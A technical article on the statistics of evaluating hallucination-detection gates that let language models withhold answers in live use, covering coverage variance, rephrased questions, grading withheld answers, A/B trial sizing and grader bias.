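| Conversation, and what happened next | To link an abstention to a retry, a handover or a rephrased question |

Withheld answers are the easiest to lose because nobody receives them. If the gate stops the model mid-answer, there is no complete answer to save. The operator can let the model finish a random sample of these interrupted answers in the background, without showing them to the user.

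### Answering the top half, one question at a time

In an offline test, "answer the top half" means sorting all the scores and answering the questions in the upper half. A live system has to decide whether to answer each question before the next one arrives, so it needs a threshold fixed in advance, and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, will vary.

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the median score of 200 calibration questions. On the next 40 questions, coverage has a standard error of

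$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{200}+\frac{0.25}{40}} = 0.087,$$

so chance alone would put it anywhere from about 33% to 67% in 95% of runs. With 1,000 new questions the range is still 42% to 58%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

To hold coverage closer to half, the system could collect 100 questions and answer the 50 with the best scores, but users would have to wait for the batch to fill, and whether someone got an answer would depend on the other questions in the batch. It could also reset the threshold to the median of the last 500 scores, but this has the weakness described for model updates: when questions get harder, the system keeps answering half of them and makes more mistakes. With a fixed threshold, a lasting change in coverage is a sign that the questions or the scores have changed.

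### A live run of 40 prompts

Yadav and colleagues tested a diffusion language model both offline and live, using school maths problems with some letters swapped. They ranked 400 held-out prompts by score and answered only the top share, so coverage was exact. The number of correct answers can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Coverage | Accuracy with the probe | Accuracy with the model's confidence | Right answers: probe | Right answers: confidence |
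|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53.3% | 44.2% | 64 | 53 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 42.5% | 101 | 85 |
| 70% | 44.3% | 40.4% | 124 | 113 |
| 100% (no gate) | 37.2% | 37.2% | 149 | 149 |

In the end-to-end run on 40 further prompts, described earlier, the fixed threshold let through 28 answers (70%) instead of half. Of those 28, 15 were correct (53.6%), compared with 20 of all 40 (50.0%). Five of the 12 withheld answers were therefore also correct.

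The accuracy of the 28 answers has a 95% interval of 36% to 71%. The gain of 3.6 points over answering everything has a rough interval of −6 to +14 points. Choosing 28 of these 40 answers at random would yield at least 15 right answers 37% of the time.

Because the live gate answered 70% of prompts, its gain should be compared with the offline gain of 7.1 points at 70% coverage, not the 13.3 points at 50%. If one more of the 28 answers the gate let through had been right, and one fewer of those it withheld, the live gain would also have been 7.1 points. The opposite change would have reduced the gain to zero. The run is therefore compatible with both the offline result and a useless probe. It also included no comparison with a gate based on the model's confidence.

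Coverage overshot by slightly more than chance would normally produce, given the range of 33% to 67% above. One possible cause is that the 40 prompts were easier, since the model got 50% of them right, compared with 37.2% of the 400. If easier prompts lead to higher scores, more answers pass. Another possible cause is that Yadav and colleagues, by their own description, set the thresholds on the same 200 prompts they used to fit the probe, not on a separate calibration set.

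Yadav and colleagues rely on the 400 prompts for evidence about accuracy. They say the live run shows only that the frozen probe can drive a working gate outside the code that fitted it. That is a fair reading, and the run was still useful because it would have exposed a fault in the live code.

### Which changes the frozen probe survived

In live use, the errors in users' text won't match those in the calibration set. Yadav and colleagues tested one frozen probe on several kinds of error. Unlike the gate's probe, this one read layer 20 instead of layer 16, and its training set included clean prompts as well as noisy ones. The table gives the probe's AUROC.

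| Test prompts | Model's confidence | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, swapped letters (as in training) | 0.575 | 0.720 |
| Maths, wrong keys | 0.613 | 0.740 |
| Maths, extra letters | 0.652 | 0.759 |
| Maths, missing words | 0.589 | 0.624 |
| Science questions, swapped letters | 0.483 | 0.503 |

The probe kept most of its advantage when the typing errors changed, except for missing words, where the gain could be due to chance. It also worked with error rates from a third of the training level to twice that level. It did not carry over to science questions from ARC-Challenge, although a probe fitted to those questions raised AUROC by 0.105. An operator could keep the same probe when the typing errors change but would need a new one for a new task. These results measure ranking, so they don't show whether a frozen threshold would have kept coverage at its target.

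Even a newly fitted probe may not help. Fitting one to each of 11 benchmarks improved the ranking on five. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, answering the half of the questions that the probe scored highest gave 55.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% when the model's confidence was used instead. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking before deployment how far the probe beats confidence in cross-validation on the training data. For all 11 tasks, this check correctly separated those where the probe helped from those where it didn't, but they call it a weak heuristic because the margin between the two groups was narrow.

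Swapping letters may distort text more than users' own typos do. When Yadav and colleagues instead replaced words with common human misspellings and left the numbers intact, the model got 76.5% of the maths problems right. A probe fitted to such text had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.633 for confidence. The problems were still benchmark questions.

### Deciding before the answer is complete

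A gate that scores the finished answer makes the user wait for the whole answer to be written, though the scoring itself takes little time. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes each took between 1.55 and 6.66 milliseconds to score a single answer, while writing and scoring the answer together took about 4.3 seconds. A user who would normally start reading at once sees nothing for those 4.3 seconds. An offline test measures the scoring time but not this wait.

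Sampling extra answers adds computation. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, the probe gave an AUROC of 0.665, checking whether one extra answer agreed with the first gave 0.711, and using ten extra answers gave 0.842. Averaging the probe's ranking with the ranking from one extra answer gave 0.754. The probe is most useful when the system can generate at most one or two extra answers, since sampling alone is better with three or more.

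#### Scoring the question

The fastest option is to score the question before the model has written anything. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HALT*, trained a small network to predict from the model's hidden states for a question whether it would answer correctly. The network runs while the model starts to write, so a low-risk answer reaches the user with no added delay. If the risk is high, the system sends the question to a stronger model or another more reliable process. They estimate that the switch takes less time than generating one token (a word or part of a word), although the user still has to wait for the stronger model.

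A detector that runs before the model answers has less information than one that also reads the answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions, and letting the detector read the answer as well as the question raised AUROC in all 12 cases, by 0.042 on average. In Yadav and colleagues' work, a probe on the prompt alone scored 0.647 and one on the answer scored 0.720. If the model can give either a right or a wrong answer to the same question, a detector that reads only the question can't tell which one it gave.

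Bhatnagar and colleagues report selective accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, using only the question:

| Share answered | Accuracy on answers | Right answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7% | 857 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 733 |
| 60% | 95.6% | 574 |
| 40% | 97.7% | 391 |

These figures conflict with the paper's data table, which gives the model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7% across the training and test questions combined. At 56.7%, even a perfect detector could reach only 70.9% accuracy at 80% coverage, so the curve must come from a much easier set of questions or contain an error. The curve is also an offline result. The first version of the paper gives the improvement in correctness from routing questions to a stronger process as "xxx", an unfilled placeholder, so it provides no evidence about the router.

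#### Stopping partway through

Obeso and colleagues' probes score each token as the model writes it. They trained the probes on labels from a larger model with web search to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. To turn a probe into a gate, they stopped the model as soon as any token's score passed a threshold and returned an abstention instead. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 and shows counts of right and wrong answers calculated from the published percentages.

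| Model | Attempted per 1,000 questions | Accuracy on attempts | Right per 1,000 | Wrong per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101 → 22 | 19.7% → 48.8% | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 761 → 191 | 27.9% → 50.4% | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 295 → 76 | 18.6% → 37.6% | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 598 → 92 | 9.1% → 23.2% | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 794 → 112 | 5.5% → 11.3% | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

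The gate removed at least 80% of the wrong answers from every model, along with 46% to 71% of the right ones. It therefore raised accuracy on the remaining answers, which withholding answers at random would not have done. But the result may still not be useful. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the gated Llama-3.3-70B scores barely higher than a system that answers nothing, and the other four score lower. Obeso and colleagues judge the method too unreliable for production because it withholds about half of the correct answers.

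Long answers would probably be harder to gate, since each extra detail could trigger a false alarm. On long-form text, Obeso and colleagues' best probes found about 70% of invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. If those false alarms were independent, a correct answer with ten such details would pass only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. Letting more correct answers through would require a much higher threshold for flagging, and the gate would then miss more invented details.

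A tester can predict some of this from stored answers. A gate that stops at the first high score withholds the same answers as one that checks the highest score in the finished text, so the tester can calculate its coverage from complete stored answers. But stored answers don't show how users react when text they have started to read disappears. The system could hold the text back until the gate has cleared it, but users would again have to wait.

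Some systems don't score every answer. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for serving language models, describes a detector whose first stage takes about 12 milliseconds to judge whether a prompt needs fact-checking. The detector skips the check for prompts such as creative writing and programming tasks. The operator should log answers to these prompts as unchecked rather than passed. Otherwise, coverage will appear to rise if the first stage skips too many prompts.

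### What happens after the gate fires

An offline test usually ends when the gate withholds an answer. A live system may then retry, search documents or send the question to a stronger model, so the result also depends on that step.

Suppose the gate in the 1,000-question example passes its 200 withheld questions to a stronger model that would get 80% of all the questions right. The withheld questions are harder than average, so the stronger model might get only 120 of them right. The system then answers everything and gets 560 + 120 = 680 right. Sending 200 random questions to the stronger model instead would give about 480 + 160 = 640. The gate therefore accounts for about 40 of the 80 right answers gained over the original 600. To measure this gain offline, the tester needs stored answers from both models.

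Changing the model's behaviour on risky questions raises the same problem. *Persona-Vector Routing* scores each prompt to decide when to alter the model's activations as it writes, aiming to suppress false statements. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 38.6% to 51.2%. The system answers every question, so lower coverage can't explain the gain. The gain could come from the choice of prompts, from the altered activations, or from both. Altering activations on the same number of randomly chosen prompts, or on all prompts, would help separate the two effects.

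Retries carry a further risk if the system keeps generating until the gate accepts an answer. If a wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that one passes within three attempts is $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. The gate's error rate on single answers doesn't measure this, so the tester should run the whole loop and grade what the user receives.

#### When users ask again

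People can get around an abstention by rephrasing the question. Suppose 1,000 users each ask one question and the gate withholds 200 of the answers. Half of those 200 users try again in different words. The gate lets through 40 of the 100 new answers, and 20 of those 40 are right.

| | Before anyone asks again | Afterwards, per message | Afterwards, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
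| Answered | 800 | 840 | 840 |
| Coverage | 80% | 76.4% | 84% |
| Right | 560 | 580 | 580 |
| Wrong | 240 | 260 | 260 |

Coverage has fallen when measured by message but risen when measured by user. There are 20 more wrong answers, although the gate has not changed. Counting by user is usually better because it shows how many people got a right answer, a wrong one or none.

Stored answers and shadow runs cannot show whether users rephrase a question after an abstention, because users see no abstentions in either. Rephrasing also shifts the question mix towards questions that the gate declined to answer the first time. The effect may build up slowly as users learn which wordings get an answer, so a trial of a few days could miss it.

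### Coverage that repeats without the accuracy

Coverage is the easiest result to monitor in live use because it requires no grading. Dooskin's study shows why steady coverage is not enough. The study used held-out stored cases rather than live traffic, but the gate and its decision rule were fixed in advance. Each case paired a web page with a changed version, and the model had to predict which had won an A/B test with real visitors. The gate accepted a prediction only if all the model's votes agreed.

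Coverage was 27.8% on the data used to develop the gate and 30.3% on 109 held-out tests, close to what Dooskin had predicted. Accuracy did not hold up as well. Dooskin measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy expected from a predictor that picks the original and the changed page as often as the model does, but at random. On the development data, kappa was 0.349, with an interval from 0.044 to 0.618. On the held-out tests it was −0.100, with an interval from −0.200 to 0, so the gated predictions did no better than chance.

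The correction matters because the changed page had won 31 of the 33 held-out tests on which the gate made a prediction. Always choosing the changed page would have been right 93.9% of the time. The gated predictions were right 75.8% of the time, which might have seemed good without that baseline. The model picked the original page six times, wrongly each time, and picked the changed page in both tests that the original had won.

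The gain did not repeat, but 33 predictions are too few to rule it out. Dooskin had calculated beforehand that confirming the gain would take about 140 predictions, and calls the result inconclusive. Because Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells the system, the decision to fix the rule in advance and publish an unfavourable result is more valuable.

The model's decisions were also repeatable, matching those of an earlier run on all 31 tests for which both runs produced a prediction. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from the model carry about as much information as two independent ones, because the model mostly repeats the same preference. A gate based on agreement can therefore keep the same coverage, and even make the same individual decisions, while being no better than chance at picking the right answers.

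## Working out the gain from live data

Suppose an operator switches on a gate and compares the month before with the month after. In the first month, half of the 1,000 questions were easy and half were hard. The model got 90% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones, for an accuracy of 70%. In the second month, 800 of the 1,000 were easy. The gate let through 800 answers, 711 of them right, so accuracy on answered questions was 88.9%. The gate produced only a little more than a third of the 18.9-point gain that the operator could report. The table shows the second month, including what the gate withheld.

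| | Questions | Right without a gate | Answered | Right among answered | Right but withheld | Wrong and withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 720 | 700 | 651 | 69 | 31 |
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 800 | 711 | 109 | 91 |

Without the gate, the model would have scored 82% on these questions, so 12 points of the rise come from the easier mix of questions and 6.9 from the gate's selection.

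The gate withheld more right answers (109) than wrong ones (91). It still did better than a random gate, because 45.5% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 18% of all answers. *Knowing When to Quit* uses the same comparison. The loss of right answers doesn't show in the before-and-after figures, because the number delivered still rose from 700 to 711. Without the gate, it would have risen to 820. Giving up 109 right answers to avoid 91 wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

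### Holding the question mix fixed

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a general method for explaining why a model's accuracy falls on new data, in its example from 70% to 61%. The method attributes part of the fall to a change in the inputs and part to a change in the model's accuracy on the same inputs. It separates the two by comparing the model's accuracy in each dataset on the same mix of inputs, all of which occur in both. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that economists have long used a similar calculation, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain income gaps between groups.

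For a gate, the operator sorts the questions into kinds and chooses a fixed mix. Let $w_j$ be the share of kind $j$ in that mix, $c_j$ the gate's coverage on that kind and $a_j$ its selective accuracy. Then

$$\text{selective accuracy at the fixed mix} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j a_j}{\sum_j w_j c_j}.$$

In the example, coverage was 87.5% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and selective accuracy was 93% and 60%. With the old mix of half easy and half hard, the formula gives an overall selective accuracy of 81%. Averaging 93% and 60% would give 76.5%, which is too low because the gate answers fewer of the hard questions.

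The gate raises accuracy by 11 points on the old mix, from 70% to 81%, and by 6.9 points on the new mix. It helps more on the old mix because much of its gain comes from declining hard questions, which are more common there. The operator should choose the mix before seeing the results, and the most useful choice is the mix the system will probably face.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Restoring the old mix means counting each hard question from the second month four times as much as an easy one, and the 1,000 questions then carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. A kind of question that appeared only after the launch can't be reweighted, because the first month had no questions like it for comparison.

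The kinds also need to be narrow enough that the questions within each stay about equally hard from month to month. If the hard questions became easier in the second month, fixing their share would not remove the whole effect. Two checks are the model's ungated accuracy within each kind, which should be about the same in both months, and coverage within each kind. If the gate suddenly answers fewer easy questions, the scores have probably drifted relative to the threshold.

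### Grading what the gate withheld

The operator can calculate the 82% only by grading the withheld answers too. A log of what users received would contain the 711 right answers and 89 wrong ones they saw, but not the 109 right answers that were withheld.

Grading a random sample of the withheld answers is enough. Suppose the operator grades 50 of the 200 and finds 27 right. The estimate for all 200 is then about 108 right, with a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 132. This puts ungated accuracy on these questions at an estimated 81.9%, plus or minus 2.4 points. The interval is narrow because the gate withheld only a fifth of the answers. The sample must be random because grading only the answers that scored just below the threshold would probably make the gate look worse than it is.

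An outside evaluator usually cannot see withheld answers. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat this as a missing-data problem. They want to estimate how accurate a system would be if it could not abstain, using only the answers it gives. This is possible if the test questions are independent of the system's training data and every kind of input has some chance of getting an answer.

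A gate with a fixed threshold breaks the second condition. It withholds every answer that scores below the threshold, so the accuracy of those answers can't be inferred from the ones users see. The operator could fix this by releasing a random 5% of the withheld answers and counting each one 20 times. But users would then receive answers that the detector scored poorly, so it is safer to save the withheld answers and grade them privately.

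Choe and colleagues combine the weighting with a prediction. Let $m(x)$ be the accuracy predicted for input $x$ from the visible answers, and $q(x)$ the probability that the system answers it. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the system answered question $i$ and 0 if it abstained, and let $s_i$ be the grade. The estimate is

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(x_i) + \frac{A_i}{q(x_i)}\big(s_i - m(x_i)\big)\right].$$

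Each question contributes its predicted accuracy. If the system answered the question, the formula also adds the prediction's error, with more weight for questions that the system rarely answers.

The method was tested on two simulated classifiers with selective accuracies of 86% and 81%. Without abstention, their accuracies were 86% and 74%, so comparing only the visible answers would have understated the difference. When random forests supplied $m$ and $q$, the 95% interval for the difference missed the true value in 5% of runs, as expected. An interval from the predictions alone missed it in 64% of runs, and one from the weights alone in 14%. When linear models were used instead, the combined method missed the true value every time. The method therefore depends on modelling the system's abstentions and accuracy well, which would be harder for open-ended questions than for the simulated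 two-dimensional inputs.

### Comparing service with and without the gate

Graded withheld answers show what the model would have told users, but not what users would have done with it. For that, the operator needs to randomly assign users to gated or ungated service over the same period. Any change in the question mix then affects both groups. If each group asked 1,000 questions with the second month's mix, the expected results would be:

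| Per 1,000 questions assigned | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 820 | 180 | 0 |
| Gate | 711 | 89 | 200 |

Comparing accuracy on only the answered questions undoes the randomisation. Random assignment makes the two sets of questions alike, but the gate then removes questions, mostly hard ones, from one of them.

The mistake can make a worse system look better. Suppose a replacement model declines all 200 hard questions and gets 680 of the 800 easy ones right. Its accuracy on answered questions is 85%, three points higher than the old model's 82%. But the old model got 720 of the same 800 easy questions right, so the replacement is five points worse on the only questions it answers. Counting right, wrong and withheld answers across all 1,000 assigned questions shows the loss, because the replacement gets 680 right and the old model got 820.

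Both groups should also use the same model, or better answers could be mistaken for better abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* notes that Feng and colleagues found this problem with classifiers in 2023.

Comparing only the answered questions raises a problem common to ratios in online experiments. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) warns that a ratio is hard to interpret if the change under test affects its denominator. Revenue per active user, for example, can rise because revenue grew or because users left. The paper recommends testing the denominator on its own and, if it has changed, studying the numerator and denominator separately. Selective accuracy always has this problem in a gate trial because the gate changes the number of answered questions, which is the denominator.

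Rephrased questions can change the number of questions too, so each user's original question should count once, with whatever answer the user finally got.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports a live trial that averages operator time over all customers. The system proposes each step in a customer's case, and a second model scores the steps that affect the customer. Low-scoring steps go to a human operator. Each group had about 15,000 customers, and the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Average operator time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39%, with automated sessions counted as zero. An average over only the sessions that still needed an operator would have been roughly 253 seconds, which would have made the system seem to slow operators down.

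Operators who did not know which group each case came from graded how well it was resolved, and the grades did not differ significantly between groups. The 39% compares the whole system with an all-human service, so it does not measure the effect of the gate alone. A separate comparison comes closer to measuring that effect because it changed only whether a person had to confirm the end of each case. Dropping that requirement cut operator time from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds, a 20% reduction that the paper reports as 25%.

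The operator should also check that the groups have the planned sizes. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), which describes experiments at eBay, calls a departure from the planned split a sample ratio mismatch. If 10,000 users should split evenly, a split of 5,200 to 4,800 is four standard errors from even and almost certainly indicates a fault. In a gate trial, a likely fault is that the log leaves out users who got an abstention.

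### How many questions a trial needs

Suppose a trial compares two gates that each answer 60% of questions, one with a selective accuracy of 80% and the other with 85%. (If their coverage differed, the comparison would first need matching.) The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of graded answers needed in each group is

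$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20 + 0.85\times0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 900.$$

At 60% coverage, each group needs 1,500 questions to produce 900 answers. Detecting a smaller gain, such as a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82%, takes about 6,000 graded answers per group, or 10,000 questions.

The choice of measure also affects how many questions the test needs. The better gate lowers wrong answers from 12% to 9% of assigned questions and raises right answers from 48% to 51%. Detecting the fall in wrong answers takes about 1,640 questions per group, while detecting the equally large rise in right answers takes about 4,360, because proportions near 50% vary more by chance than those near 10%.

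Testing both systems on the same questions can save many of these, because shared errors cancel in the difference. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) compared two similar algorithms in one set-up and found that using separate groups led to the wrong choice in 27.5% of 10,000 trials, compared with 9.1% when using shared offline data.

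A gate doesn't change the model's answers, so an operator can easily compare results with and without it on the same questions. If the operator grades all 1,000 answers in the opening example, including the withheld ones, the 6.9-point gain has a standard error of about 0.9 points. With two separate groups of 1,000 questions each, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and matching the smaller error would take nearly four times as many questions per group. Separate groups are still necessary for measuring how users react.

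#### Users who ask more than once

The formula assumes independent answers, but one person's questions tend to be similar. If each user asks $m$ questions and the correlation between results for the same user is $\rho$, the required number of questions is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With five questions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the 1,500 questions become 2,100. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes sample-size calculations and standard errors that account for questions grouped in this way.

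The correlation is hard to know in advance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical-style trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate it well. An operator can plan for a range instead. In this example, correlations from 0.05 to 0.2 would require 1,800 to 2,700 questions. Standard errors also come out too small when there are only a few groups, even with methods designed for grouped data, according to the same paper. A trial at six companies, with assignment by company, would have this problem no matter how many questions their staff asked.

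#### Mistakes by the grader

Suppose an automatic grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones. If these rates are the same in both groups, the grader multiplies any difference between the groups' shares of right answers by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. True shares of 80% and 85% become 73% and 77.25%, and the trial needs about 1,620 graded answers per group instead of 900.

Unequal accuracy is worse because it can reverse the result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with the same grader. A new system is truly 2 points better, but the grader's acceptance rate for right answers is 3 points lower on the new system than on the old one. The measured difference is −0.25 points. Collecting more questions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. A gate can cause unequal accuracy by changing which answers are graded, for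 instance if the grader makes more mistakes on hard questions.

The remedy is to have people grade a random sample from each group. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the human grades to estimate and remove the automatic grader's bias. The simplest version subtracts the bias measured on the sample from the accuracy the grader reports overall. For example, suppose the grader marks 85% of 900 answers right. On a random 100 of them, it marks 86 right and a person marks 82 right. The grader's accuracy figure is 4 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected accuracy is 81%.

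The correction has its own uncertainty. If the grader and the person disagreed on eight of the 100 answers, the correction's 95% interval would be about ±5.5 points, too wide to establish a five-point gain. But skipping the correction isn't safe either, because in Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw grades from a language model produced too many false positives, even when the model agreed closely with people.

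Adding more automatic graders helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models from seven families made such similar mistakes that together they were about as informative as two independent graders. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member on any dataset.

### When an offline gain predicts a live one

Live trials are slow, so a team may want to launch a new detector on its offline results alone. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, says this requires what he calls trial-level surrogacy, meaning that across a class of similar changes, a change's effect on the offline score must predict its effect on the online outcome. A grader's agreement with people about individual answers doesn't establish this. Schultzberg proves that an offline score can fully account for the effect on users within every launch and still not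 predict which launches will help.

If $\tau_S$ is a change's true effect on the offline score and $\tau_Y$ its true effect online, a summary of the relationship is

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tau_S,\tau_Y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\tau_S)\operatorname{Var}(\tau_Y)},$$

calculated across changes. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Noise in the measured effects makes the relationship look weaker. In Schultzberg's main example, a true value of 0.6 appears as 0.24. The correction subtracts the known noise from the variances.

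His method for deciding which changes can skip a live trial rests on these conditions:

- The team defines the class of changes before looking at the results. Pooling two classes that each have an $R^2$ of 0 can produce a value of 0.81.
- Past changes and the next one come from the same population.
- Errors in the offline and online measurements are uncorrelated, and their variances are known. Using the same user sessions for both measurements could break this. With an error correlation of 0.3, a true value of 0.6 came out at 0.86 on average.
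- The true effects follow a joint normal distribution. When one simulated change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship, 26% of the changes launched did not help, against a limit of 10%.
- The team keeps running live trials on a random share of the changes it would otherwise launch untested.

The last condition resembles the need to grade withheld answers, because the online effect of a change isn't measured if it launches without a trial. In one simulation, some changes began to raise the offline score while making the online outcome worse, and the share of launched changes that did not help rose to 31%. Running live trials on 40% of launches detected the problem in 96% of runs, while monitoring only the ordinary trials detected it in 1.7%.

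A team's own records often violate the second condition, since many teams run a live trial only after a change has passed an offline check. Schultzberg shows that this filter can make the relationship look perfect after the noise correction, with a true value of 0.6 estimated as 1. One would expect the relationship to look weaker, because the remaining offline effects cover a narrower range.

In his example, the true effects have a variance of 1 and the measurement noise a variance of 0.5, so measured offline effects have a variance of 1.5. Keeping only changes with above-average offline results cuts this to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise then gives an estimated true variance of about 0.05 instead of 1. Dividing by this gives an $R^2$ of about 2.4, which is impossible, so the method sets it to 1. A team that trusted this figure would launch too many changes without a trial. The team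 can correct the estimate for the filter only if it knows the old rule.

Even a fairly strong relationship replaces few trials. With a true $R^2$ of 0.6 and a 10% limit on the risk that a launched change doesn't help, Schultzberg's rule launches 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to a live trial.

The evidence on how often offline gains carry over is mixed. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy and found an $R^2$ of 0.023, so every change would have needed a trial. The weak relationship is not surprising, because the offline score rated how informative a headline was, while the online outcome was clicks. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise does not explain the low $R^2$. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports a strong correlation between offline simulations and online outcomes at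 the bank Nubank, with results from five deployments. Five would be too few to estimate a correlation precisely, since a correlation of 0.8 across five launches has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

An offline gain can also have the right sign but overstate the benefit to users. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model developed for a food-delivery company and compares it online with the commercial model it was meant to replace. Over five updates, the new model's offline failure rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, well below the commercial model's 4.60%. User satisfaction with the new model started 4.6 points below that of the commercial model and was 0.3 and then 1.7 points above it in the last two versions, which the paper describes as parity.

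### What a report must state

A system that can decline needs at least two accuracy figures. Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026), in *V2G*, a study of methods for linking genes to traits, give both. One method was right in 49.3% of the 219 cases for which it made a prediction, but in only 36.5% of all 296 when the cases it skipped counted as failures. For a reader to check a gain from live data, the report needs to state:

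- the dates, how the operator assigned users, and how many users and questions each group had
- right, wrong and withheld answers per question assigned, with timeouts and ungradable answers listed separately
- the question mix in each group, and the gain at one fixed mix
- how many withheld answers the operator graded, how the operator chose them, and how many were right
- the versions of the model, detector and threshold, and any changes during the trial
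- the result for a simple confidence score at the same coverage
- the grader's error rates in each group, checked against people
- the planned sample size, and an interval that allows for repeated questions from the same user
- for any claim that rests on offline results alone, which past launches support it and how the team selected them.
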